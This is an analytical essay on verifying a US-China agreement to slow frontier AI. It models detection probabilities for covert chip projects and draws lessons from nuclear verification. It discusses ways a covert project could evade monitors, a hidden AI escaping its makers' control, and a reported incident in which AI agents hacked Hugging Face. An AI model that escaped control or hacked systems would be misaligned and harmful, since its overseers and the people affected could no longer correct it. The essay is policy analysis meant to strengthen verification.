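American leaders currently see a lot to lose from restraint. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping on 25 September, Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that the two sides agreed only to keep talking and to discuss how to notify each other about incidents.

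Domestic approval would also be difficult. Siegel (2026) reports in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* that the White House adviser David Sacks has suggested that campaigns to slow AI are manufactured, and that Trump has said only China is happy about opposition to AI and data centres. A senator who supported limits would risk the same accusations, and might insist on very strict verification as protection.

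China is cautious for different reasons. It has long avoided bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind, and its officials worry that talk of safety is a pretext for keeping it behind. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a similar warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, said before the September summit that he was not optimistic about anything beyond a statement of principles, and that further progress might require an accident or crisis.

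Some people in China are more favourable to limits. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said models should not be allowed to keep improving themselves without human involvement. A government adviser said China may no longer need to make AI talks conditional on access to American chips, because Chinese companies have released so many impressive models. China has no equivalent of a Senate vote, but several agencies share responsibility for AI. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the Communist Party may be ready to create a central group to coordinate them.

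The official AI talks of 2024 failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese preferred broader ones. This resembles the dispute of 1946, but it is weak evidence about verification. None of these remarks indicates what detection probability either government would accept. The Chinese remarks come mostly from academics, an unnamed adviser and state-linked media, who cannot commit the government.

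States without frontier AI have little ability to monitor a superpower on their own, and could not respond to a violation by building a comparable model. They therefore have good reason to want strict verification, but little power to insist on it. The September appeal by the leaders of 21 countries suggests an interest in outside checks but leaves open how good they must be.

Inspections may harm these states less. Vaynman and Volpe describe how West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would steal industrial secrets. The officials also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. A country that hosts large data centres might weigh inspections in a similar way, although its foreign customers would also have secrets in those data centres.

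### Whether a leader or a follower has more to fear

Daley thinks a country that is behind may welcome monitoring, because warning of a rival's progress reduces the danger of surprise. If a large lead would bring lasting power, the country ahead has no incentive to give that warning.

The follower also has more to fear from any one hidden project. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* estimates that China has about a seventh of America's computing power. If the United States secretly diverted 5 per cent of its chips, the hidden project would have about 35 per cent as much computing power as all of China. China would also start its response from behind, whereas Gan's model gives both countries the same time to respond. A leader deceived by a follower could lose its advantage, but it would usually have more chips to help it recover.

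China can learn a lot about American companies from the press, court cases and financial filings, while the United States has fewer such sources on China. These sources might reveal a large commercial project but would be much less useful for detecting a secret military one.

A follower should therefore want strict monitoring of the leader, yet weaker states have often resisted being inspected themselves. Britain did in the 1930s, and so did the Soviet Union when it rejected Open Skies. Inspectors in Chinese data centres might learn how far behind China was and which shortages held it back, and this would help American officials decide what to stop selling it. China might accept an agreement that gave its inspectors more access than American ones, but the US Senate would be very unlikely to approve it.

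## Whether AI demands a stricter standard than nuclear arms

If Russia had secretly deployed 50 extra warheads under New START, it would have added about 3 per cent to its permitted force of 1,550. The United States could still have retaliated against any attack, so it could tolerate some doubt about Russian compliance. A hidden AI project might matter far more. If the first state to build vastly superior AI gained a decisive advantage, one missed violation could leave every other state permanently unable to resist that state.

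### A gain that penalties cannot offset

In the earlier break-even example, complying was worth 10 to a state, cheating undetected was worth 20 and getting caught was worth −20. A 25 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter it. If cheating undetected is worth 200 instead, the required detection probability is

(200 − 10) / (200 + 20) = 86 per cent

A heavier penalty could in theory bring the figure back down to 25 per cent, but the payoff for getting caught would have to be −560, 28 times as bad as before. It is hard to think of a penalty that severe short of a major war.

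The penalty also has to arrive in time. A state that hid missiles would still face an opponent able to punish it years later, whereas a state that had gained a decisive advantage from AI could ignore sanctions and threats. Finding its project after it had succeeded would be no better than missing it, so monitors would need an 86 per cent chance of detecting the project while there was still time to respond. Even then, a leader who misjudged the odds might cheat and succeed. A government that could not survive that outcome would want monitoring good enough to stop a project. In Gan's model, stopping a project takes about eight times as many findings a month as deterring one.

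Stricter detection also brings more false alarms unless the evidence improves. When undetected cheating is worth 20, the earlier monitor that checked 1,000 data centres can deter a violation with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, or about one false alarm. Raising that value to 200 raises the rate needed for deterrence to about 3.5 per cent, or 35 false alarms.

A standard of 86 per cent would have a precedent. The IAEA sets its high level of detection probability at 90 per cent, and its inspectors also deal with states for which a first nuclear weapon would change a great deal. AI may resemble that problem more than it resembles limits on large arsenals. But the 90 per cent applies only to declared material, and a covert AI project is more like a secret enrichment plant, which that figure does not cover.

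### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed argument that a covert project would probably fail is in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A. *AI 2040* recommends the agreement between the United States and China, but predicts what happens afterwards. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises its position as accepting that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

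The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how investigators would find the chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records would lead investigators to most of the rest. The team estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to sites that both could inspect.

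In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents and uses them for a covert project. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has about 0.25% of the world's computing power and about 0.5% of what researchers were using.

China might hide more than that. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million, three times the figure in the branch, but it does not account for the chance that monitors find the chips later.

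A covert project would be slow because AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for training. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a post about further research, gives the team's best guess that cutting computing power by a factor of ten would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to eight times. The table shows how long a covert project would need to do what a leading company would do in one year, assuming that each further tenfold cut has the same effect.

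| Covert project's computing power | If ten times less means 3.5 times slower | 6 times slower (best guess) | 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the leading company's | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| One thirtieth | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| One hundredth | 12 years | 36 years | 64 years |

In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated that a covert project would have about one thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the agreement. The agreement takes full effect in 2030, when an unrestricted race would have been about a year from superintelligence. The best guess is therefore that a covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The permitted projects would match the best human experts in the mid-2030s, so the covert project would trail them for years.

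In the scenario, such a project has less than a 10 per cent chance of success, because it would have to both avoid detection and progress fast enough. More precisely, the team member estimated a chance of around 10 per cent that a covert project would reach "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. TED-AI is the team's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental tasks. The same person thought the agreement had about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously deteriorating by then. On these figures, secret cheating is a much smaller danger than an open breakdown.

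### Whether a 10 per cent chance would deter anyone

The scenario concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting. With a gain of 200 from success and a penalty for every failure, the average payoff from cheating is

0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × (−20) = 2

This is less than the 10 from complying, so the conclusion holds. It would stop holding if success were worth more than 280.

However, some projects would fail because they were too slow, without anyone noticing them. The states running them would suffer no penalty and would keep the benefits of the agreement. If an unnoticed failure is worth 10, the same as complying, then removing the incentive to cheat requires monitors to catch at least 63 per cent of all attempts. A 10 per cent chance of success means that an attempt would probably fail, but good monitoring is still needed to deter states from trying.

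Some critics argue that China would benefit from joining the agreement and cheating, whether or not its secret project succeeded, because the agreement would slow the United States. But China would get that benefit by complying too, so it isn't a reason to cheat. The objection matters more for the choice between signing and refusing, because the prospect of slowing the United States gives a government that intends to cheat a reason to sign.

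### Doubts about the estimate

Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and Larsen says they remain substantially uncertain. In the table, a project with one thirtieth of a leading company's computing power would finish in 2044 at the best-guess rate, but in 2036 at the pessimistic end of the range. A project with a tenth of the computing power would also finish in 2036 at the best-guess rate.

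A covert project could also save time by stealing the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the best permitted model, so that it would not have to repeat the training. It could also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Larsen lists both as open problems. The scenario assumes that the permitted projects soon become confident that they can prevent theft. Otherwise, they would stay paused.

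Plan A makes some of this copying legal, because it requires companies to publish all their AI research. A covert project would learn of every new method the permitted projects discovered. Plan A therefore aims for most progress to come from larger training runs rather than new methods.

A small project might also discover a much more efficient kind of AI, perhaps one modelled on the brain. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the scenario replied that sudden improvements that work with little computing power have been rare, and that people have long tried to copy the brain without success. This suggests that a breakthrough is unlikely in any single year, but the covert project has ten years in which to find one. The transformer brought an estimated sevenfold saving, and a secret discovery of that size would remove much of a thirtyfold disadvantage.

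Alexander accepts that the argument from computing power will eventually fail. If people could train a dangerous model on the hardware of an ordinary university laboratory, anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers, and two states that distrusted each other could no longer make a reliable agreement. This is one reason Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two.

A project might also fail to stay secret for that long. A large one needs staff who might talk, and Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could expose a hidden site. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* concludes that similar obstacles, including the need for workers, electricity and capital, make secret progress inside AI companies less likely but do not rule it out. One reason secrecy remains possible is that AI systems could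 do much of the work, leaving fewer people who might leak. Whistleblowers would then become less useful as a covert project advanced and finding it became more urgent.

### The cheater's own risk and the alternative of a race

A state that hides an AI project might fear that the AI will turn against it, which is not normally a concern for a state that hides a missile. That fear makes success less attractive. Suppose a successful project has a 50 per cent chance of escaping its makers' control, an outcome they value at −100. The average value of success then falls from 200 to 50, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating falls from 86 to 57 per cent.

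This helps only if the leaders believe the danger is real. The AI Futures Project expects people to lose effective control of superintelligent AI if the present race continues, but a government that agreed would probably need little deterring. Leaders willing to start a covert project probably think they can control the result. They could also use the safety research that Plan A requires the permitted projects to publish. Fear of a full-scale disaster also doesn't prevent smaller violations. Two governments that were very worried about AI would choose a low limit, but each might still gain by slightly exceeding it.

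Another argument against demanding strict verification is that having no agreement may be worse than having an imperfectly verified one. Harold Brown made this argument about SALT II. In an AI race without an agreement, a rival does not have to hide its project or make do with a small share of the world's chips, so its chance of gaining a decisive advantage may be well above 10 per cent.

The team's estimates allow a rough comparison. Let r be the chance that a full-speed race ends in catastrophe. Suppose the agreement has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing into such a race, and count the whole 10 per cent chance of a successful covert project as a catastrophe too. The risk under the agreement is then at most

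0.5r + 0.1

If r is 80 per cent, the agreement cuts the risk to 50 per cent. If r is 10 per cent, the agreement raises the risk to 15 per cent. It lowers the risk only when r is above 20 per cent. This calculation leaves out the dangers of the AI that the agreement permits, so the true break-even point would be higher. People who think a race is extremely dangerous can therefore accept quite poor verification, while those who think it is fairly safe have good reason to refuse it.

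### What the nuclear record can teach

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study of six layers of verification, reviewed the methods, record and politics of verification under three types of nuclear agreement. Baker then drew lessons for verifying AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement could be reduced to levels that governments had managed successfully in nuclear arms control.

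Baker wanted researchers to develop secure and affordable ways for inspectors to check hardware without exposing secrets. Baker also wanted governments to build an initial, incomplete verification system, with powers and precedents that would let them close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

The cost of the first task looks manageable, though the engineering may not be. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But this money would pay for monitoring only at declared sites.

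The second task depends on surviving early mistakes. The IAEA gained much stronger powers after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them. This was possible because Iraq had not yet built a bomb. If the first serious AI violation brought a decisive advantage, governments would have no chance to learn from it. Baker's comparison therefore supports the view that AI verification can become about as good as nuclear verification, but does not establish that this would be good enough.

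### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest a way for states to manage with much less formal verification. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

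MAIM has an advantage over ordinary penalties. A successful attack takes away the gain itself, so rivals do not have to find a punishment large enough to outweigh it. They also do not have to prove a treaty violation to a board, or even have a treaty. Spying that gives a government good reason for suspicion might be enough.

But a government cannot sabotage a project it does not know about. MAIM may work against a data centre large enough to be seen from space, but it does little to stop a project using 500,000 hidden chips, and it gives states a reason to hide or disperse the rest of their chips. Sabotage can also fail. If attacks stop only nine in ten of the projects that monitors find, the required detection probability in the example with a gain of 200 rises from 86 to 96 per cent. MAIM could therefore replace inspections of known projects, but it is a poor substitute for detecting covert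 ones.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a related threat, called mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's new data centres. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect missiles in flight and each side knows what the other can see. AI offers no such signal, so a government would have to rely on experts who often disagree about how dangerous a project is, and its rival could not predict what would provoke an attack.

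A state could also use the same power for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, it might gain by destroying both countries' data centres, and an unstable leader in either country might do so for no good reason. The essay also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point, and could therefore lead to repeated standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

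One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even this version would significantly improve on the present situation. That may be true of the whole plan, since it would also make AI research public. But the reply does not address the objection about the missing signal, which applies at least as strongly to MAIM, where states may not have agreed on any limits.

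Attacks can also make later verification harder, as the IAEA has found in Iran. A state whose data centres had been attacked would have good reason to hide any surviving chips, and a nuclear-armed state might retaliate.

### Three disagreements behind the numbers

Much of the disagreement about the right standard is about how decisive a lead would be, how likely a small project is to achieve one, and whether others could still respond. The table shows the detection probability needed to deter cheating for different values of the first two. It keeps the values of 10 for complying and −20 for getting caught, and assumes that an undetected project that fails leaves the state no worse off than if it had complied.

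| Chance that an undetected project succeeds | Success is worth 20 | Success is worth 200 | Success is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 86% | 97% |
| 50% | 14% | 76% | 94% |
| 20% | 6% | 56% | 87% |
| 10% | 3% | 39% | 77% |

A much lower chance of detection is enough to deter a slow, unreliable project, unless success is valuable enough. When success is worth 1,000, monitors need a 77 per cent chance of detecting even a project that would fail nine times in ten.

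Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt the highest estimates of what an AI lead is worth. An interview by Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast describes seeking dominance as a huge and unlikely gamble, even for a country whose AI made a first strike 95 per cent effective. Against 1,550 warheads, such a strike would leave nearly 80. The most likely way to prevent retaliation may be a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, since AI can do little about command bunkers 700 metres underground. Very fast AI progress could also give one state an advantage before others had adapted their defences. A lead of a few months might therefore be worth little or a great deal, and nobody can yet tell which is more likely.

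The value of a lead also depends on what the agreement permits. If every country has AI as good as the best human experts, that AI would greatly help them defend against a covert project whose AI is slightly better. The same project would face much weaker opposition under a near-total ban. But a covert project could also seize permitted data centres and robot factories. A secret model running on 500,000 chips could do far more if its owner suddenly connected it to millions more.

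A shortage of chips would slow a covert project, but it would also help the other side respond. The team's best guess is that a leading company with 30 times the computing power could repeat five years of a covert project's work in about four months, provided its data centres were still running and its government was willing to restart a dangerous race. In Gan's model, the government is sometimes unwilling. If the response stopped only half of the projects that monitors found, and the rest continued unaffected, every figure in the table would double. A requirement of 39 per cent would become 78 per cent, and any requirement that started above 50 per cent would be impossible to meet because it would exceed 100.

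## Verification as gradual reassurance

For a very valuable AI project, the detection probability needed to deter cheating may be higher than any monitoring system can reach. But monitoring also gives a government evidence about whether its rival is cheating, and this evidence can build up over years. A government that begins with serious doubts may become confident enough that its rival is complying to accept stricter limits, even without proof.

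### Five clean years

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is secretly breaking an agreement. If the rival is cheating, monitors have a 30 per cent chance of finding out each year. Five years pass and they find nothing.

If 200 of 1,000 states in the rival's position were cheating, 0.7⁵ of the cheats, or about 17 per cent (34 states), would escape detection for five years. The 800 honest states would also have clean records, so a state with a clean record would have a 34 in 834 chance of being a cheat, or about 4 per cent.

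This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. If the suspicion at the start is s and the yearly detection probability is d, the suspicion after n clean years is

s(1 − d)ⁿ / [s(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − s]

| Clean years | Government that starts at 20% | Government that starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 41% |
| 2 | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |
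| 5 | 4% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3% |

How low the suspicion has to fall depends on how much the government would lose if it were deceived. At a suspicion of 20 per cent, a new commitment is worthwhile if that loss would be less than four times the gain from honest cooperation. At 4 per cent, the loss can be up to 24 times the gain. It therefore makes sense to start with commitments that a cheat could exploit only a little, and to add riskier ones as the record grows.

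Suspicion can return much faster than it fell. Suppose monitors also have a 5 per cent chance each year of raising a false alarm about an honest state. Five clean years would then reduce suspicion to 5 per cent, and one alarm in the sixth year would raise it to 25 per cent, higher than at the start.

### When monitors look in the wrong place

The 4 per cent figure is right only if monitors have a 30 per cent chance of catching the kind of cheating the rival has chosen. If they watch only declared data centres while the rival trains its model in a secret one, their clean reports should leave the suspicion at 20 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. IAEA inspectors had this problem in Iraq in the 1980s.

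A government usually won't know which route a cheat would take. Suppose that 100 of the 200 cheats use a route that monitors watch and 100 use one that they don't. After five clean years, 17 of the first hundred and all of the second remain, so the suspicion is 13 per cent. It can never fall below 11 per cent, because cheats on the unwatched route never get caught. The government would be more reassured if the monitors could split their effort and have a 15 per cent chance each year of catching a cheat on either route. The suspicion would then be 10 per cent after five years and 5 per cent after ten.

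Clean years are also poor evidence about a state that is waiting for a better moment to cheat, or whose leaders may change their minds. If a complying state has a 2 per cent chance of starting to cheat each year, suspicion settles at about 5 per cent, and further clean years do not lower it.

### Military exercises in Europe

Military openness in Europe grew in stages. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional. At Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and doubled the notice period. They also agreed to a few short-notice inspections a year that the host could not refuse. American officers carried out the first one on Soviet territory in August 1987, near Minsk, less than four months before the United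 States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty.

The notices were useful because other countries could compare them with what they saw, as Washington and Moscow later did with their New START data exchanges. After 1975, countries could treat an unannounced large exercise near a border as a warning, whereas previously such an exercise could have had many purposes.

The order of events does not prove that notifications led to inspections and inspections to disarmament. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and changed Soviet policy on all of these matters, so he may have been the main cause of both the Stockholm inspections and the INF Treaty. The earlier steps at least gave both sides some practice.

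### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa had to reassure other countries about a weapons programme it had already ended. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs, which President F. W. de Klerk ordered dismantled in 1990. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, but did not mention the bombs. De Klerk revealed them to parliament in March 1993.

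The government then gave inspectors far more access than its safeguards agreement required. They visited former weapons buildings, interviewed people who had worked there, and watched South Africa disable two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. But the bombs were already gone when the inspectors came, and officials had destroyed many of the documents about them.

The inspectors therefore worked from the operating records of the enrichment plant. They estimated how much highly enriched uranium it could have made and compared that estimate with the declared stock. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235. After more work, the inspectors judged that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the uncertainties in old records. In 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign of an incomplete declaration or a continuing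 weapons programme. The agency did not conclude until around 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Voluntary openness can change beliefs much faster than routine monitoring, because a cheat would find it hard to imitate. Suppose that 80 per cent of states that had disarmed would offer such openness, but only 5 per cent of states with something to hide. The offer alone would then reduce the estimated probability that a state is cheating from 20 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

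South Africa was an unusually easy case. De Klerk's government wanted to end the country's isolation, had no nuclear-armed neighbour, and had decided to give up the bombs before inspections began. The country's experience still supports keeping operating records. For an AI programme, these would be logs of how its chips were used. Without them, a state could struggle to show later that it had stopped the programme.

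### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists began preparing to verify a complete nuclear test ban long before governments were ready to negotiate one. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which would work out how countries could share seismic data. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War. They did not judge whether anyone had broken an agreement, so governments that opposed a complete ban could take part.

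The group tested its methods in three large trials. In late 1984, 37 countries spent two months exchanging basic measurements, such as the arrival times of seismic waves, from about 75 stations. In 1991, 34 countries also exchanged full recordings, which are much more useful for telling an explosion from an earthquake. A third trial began in January 1995 and became the starting point for the treaty's monitoring network.

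Formal negotiations on the test-ban treaty opened in January 1994 and took less than three years. Diplomats could adopt much of a seismic network that scientists from many countries had already designed and tried, which must have saved a lot of time. The group had kept the technical work going through years when a ban was politically impossible. Its work did not make the negotiations start sooner, since they had to wait for the Cold War to end, and it did not persuade the US Senate to approve the treaty in 1999.

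### Proposals to prepare for AI verification

In November 2026, the non-profit Safe AI Forum published a joint Chinese and Western paper by Shih and colleagues, which is the closest AI counterpart so far to the seismologists' early work. It examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, nobody can verify that a company develops AI responsibly, but inspectors might be able to verify that a certain data centre did no training above 10²⁵ FLOP in March.

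Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust, because a government is unlikely to rely on a sensor that its rival designed alone. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious measures. The work is at a much earlier stage than the 1984 trial, when countries were already exchanging real data.

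*Demonstrating Restraint* considers a different kind of reassurance: how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first. The paper argues that partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States is about to get one.

Suppose a rival would attack only if it put the danger to its survival above 8 per cent. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of hostile use was below 8 per cent. If the rival thought there was a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, the United States would only have to convince it that the chance of hostile use was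 below 32 per cent.

A state can try to reassure a rival with a costly signal, an action that a state with bad intentions would be reluctant to take. For instance, a president could publicly promise restraint, and would lose credibility by breaking the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two weaknesses in such signals. The gains from dominance might be so large that an aggressive government would promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its promise and accept the damage to its reputation. A sincere government might also change its mind or lose an election. The first case is the waiting state from the arithmetic above, and the second is the changing state. In both cases, monitors would have no violation to find before the promise was broken.

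*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers measures that would make it very difficult for the United States to attack its rivals even if it wanted to. These would avoid both problems, but some depend on technology that does not exist yet.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the official US-China talks to prepare for verification. The two governments would first discuss which technologies they might use and whether to check each other directly or rely on a third party. The United States would set up a consortium of government and industry to build test sites, run prize competitions and construct a fully verifiable data centre. Countries with national AI institutes would also work on verification methods, partly because American and Chinese companies use many chips in other countries.

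The think tank wants a slowdown to be an option if AI starts to automate its own development and the risks turn out to be serious, but it does not call for one now. But it also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. China already objects to measures that would stop it catching up, so it may see these controls as evidence of American intentions and give less weight to the offer of joint preparation.

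Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a smaller start, in which the two countries would share selected information about emerging threats and about how to test models for dangerous abilities such as discovering new pathogens. Officials would handle the sensitive parts, and unofficial meetings of experts would cover the rest.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Official talks began to take shape in September 2026. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House uses "super intelligence", its new name for AI, in describing both. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), a notice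 from China's state news agency, describes the same two commitments. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two militaries will also sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel include no means of verification or enforcement and don't restrain AI development. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

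It is also unclear, Berkowitz notes, which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Nor is it clear whether the United States would have to tell China about a future incident like the one in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

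A year without alerts would be almost worthless as evidence, since an honest state with nothing to report and a dishonest one hiding an accident would both be silent. The channel could produce some evidence if one government learned of an incident independently and waited to see whether the other reported it. Suppose an honest state reports 80 per cent of its incidents and a deceptive one 40 per cent. One such report would lower a 20 per cent suspicion of deception to 11 per cent. But this would be evidence only of candour about accidents, since a government could report every accident while hiding a forbidden training run.

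The channel may still be useful in a crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two sides need only recognize that they share certain vulnerabilities and do not have to trust each other first. Sun thinks agreed contacts and a common way to classify incidents would help each side establish the facts before it misjudged the other. But in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Lim and Kok also note that the plan does not involve the private companies that build the models.

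### False confidence

Weak measures can make a government feel safer than it is. Suppose officials believe that monitors have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation each year, but the true figure is 5 per cent. After five years in which monitors catch nothing, officials would put the chance that the other side is cheating at 4 per cent when it should be 16. They might then accept a commitment on which the loss from being deceived would be 20 times the gain from honest cooperation, although the evidence justifies risking a loss of only about five times the gain.

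This mistake would be easy to make with AI because, as Baker and colleagues warned in 2025, researchers had yet to build or stress-test some of the verification technology. The public may also assume that a dialogue about AI safety makes AI safer, even if it involves no checks.

Joint trials, which Daley also recommends, are the best answer to this objection. One team would hide a training run of known size in a real data centre and another would look for it, so both governments could measure the detection probability instead of guessing it. Even a poor result would be useful, because it would stop officials from treating years without a detected violation as stronger evidence than they were. Trials would help much less with secret sites, because a team in an exercise may not hide a building as well as a state that is really cheating.

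### Small steps in place of limits

Another danger is that governments take the easy steps and then stop. The limited test ban of 1963 ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and much of the public pressure for a complete ban faded as the fallout declined. Each country carried out about two thirds of its nuclear tests after signing the treaty. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, even in years when they were close to war, but have never agreed to limit their arsenals.

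An AI dialogue could develop the same way. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the incident channel was easily achievable but would do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

These examples do not show that the small steps prevented larger ones. In 1963 the two sides could not agree on inspections, so the likely alternative to a limited ban was no ban. India and Pakistan would probably have built up their arsenals even without the lists. The objection is strongest when a government uses a small step as a reason to refuse a larger one it could otherwise have accepted. Negotiators can make this harder by specifying what follows each step and by when. For example, if a dialogue were due to lead to a joint trial within a year, missing that deadline would be a visible failure.

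### Whether trust can grow fast enough

The seismologists had 18 years before negotiations began. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while rapid progress in AI creates pressure to work much faster. Diplomacy has not kept up. Before the September summit, Xiao pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that China and the United States had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

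The five clean years in the example are a long time for AI. At Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains, a hidden project would need 100,000 times less computation by the end and would be much harder to find. The response window might shrink too, as in Gan's model. If the yearly chance of detection started at 30 per cent and halved each year, the suspicion would be about 12 per cent after five clean years instead of 4, and it would never fall below 11 per cent.

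One reply is that confidence depends on how many independent chances monitors have had to find a violation, and time matters only because it limits that number. If monitors had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation each month and found nothing for five months, the estimated probability of a violation would fall from 20 to 4 per cent. Sensors in declared data centres might achieve that detection rate, but not against a disguise that keeps working month after month.

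In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact can do without trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This would save time, since the two countries could agree on the warning signs while still suspicious of each other. But each would need to know that the other had applied the brakes, so the agreement would need good verification on the day it took effect.

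That strengthens the case for preparing early. Barnett considers a refusal to accept international verification reversible, but thinks algorithmic progress or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. A government that starts joint trials too soon wastes some money and may reveal a few secrets. If it waits until it wants an agreement to limit AI, it may have to decide whether to sign before monitors have had time to reassure it.
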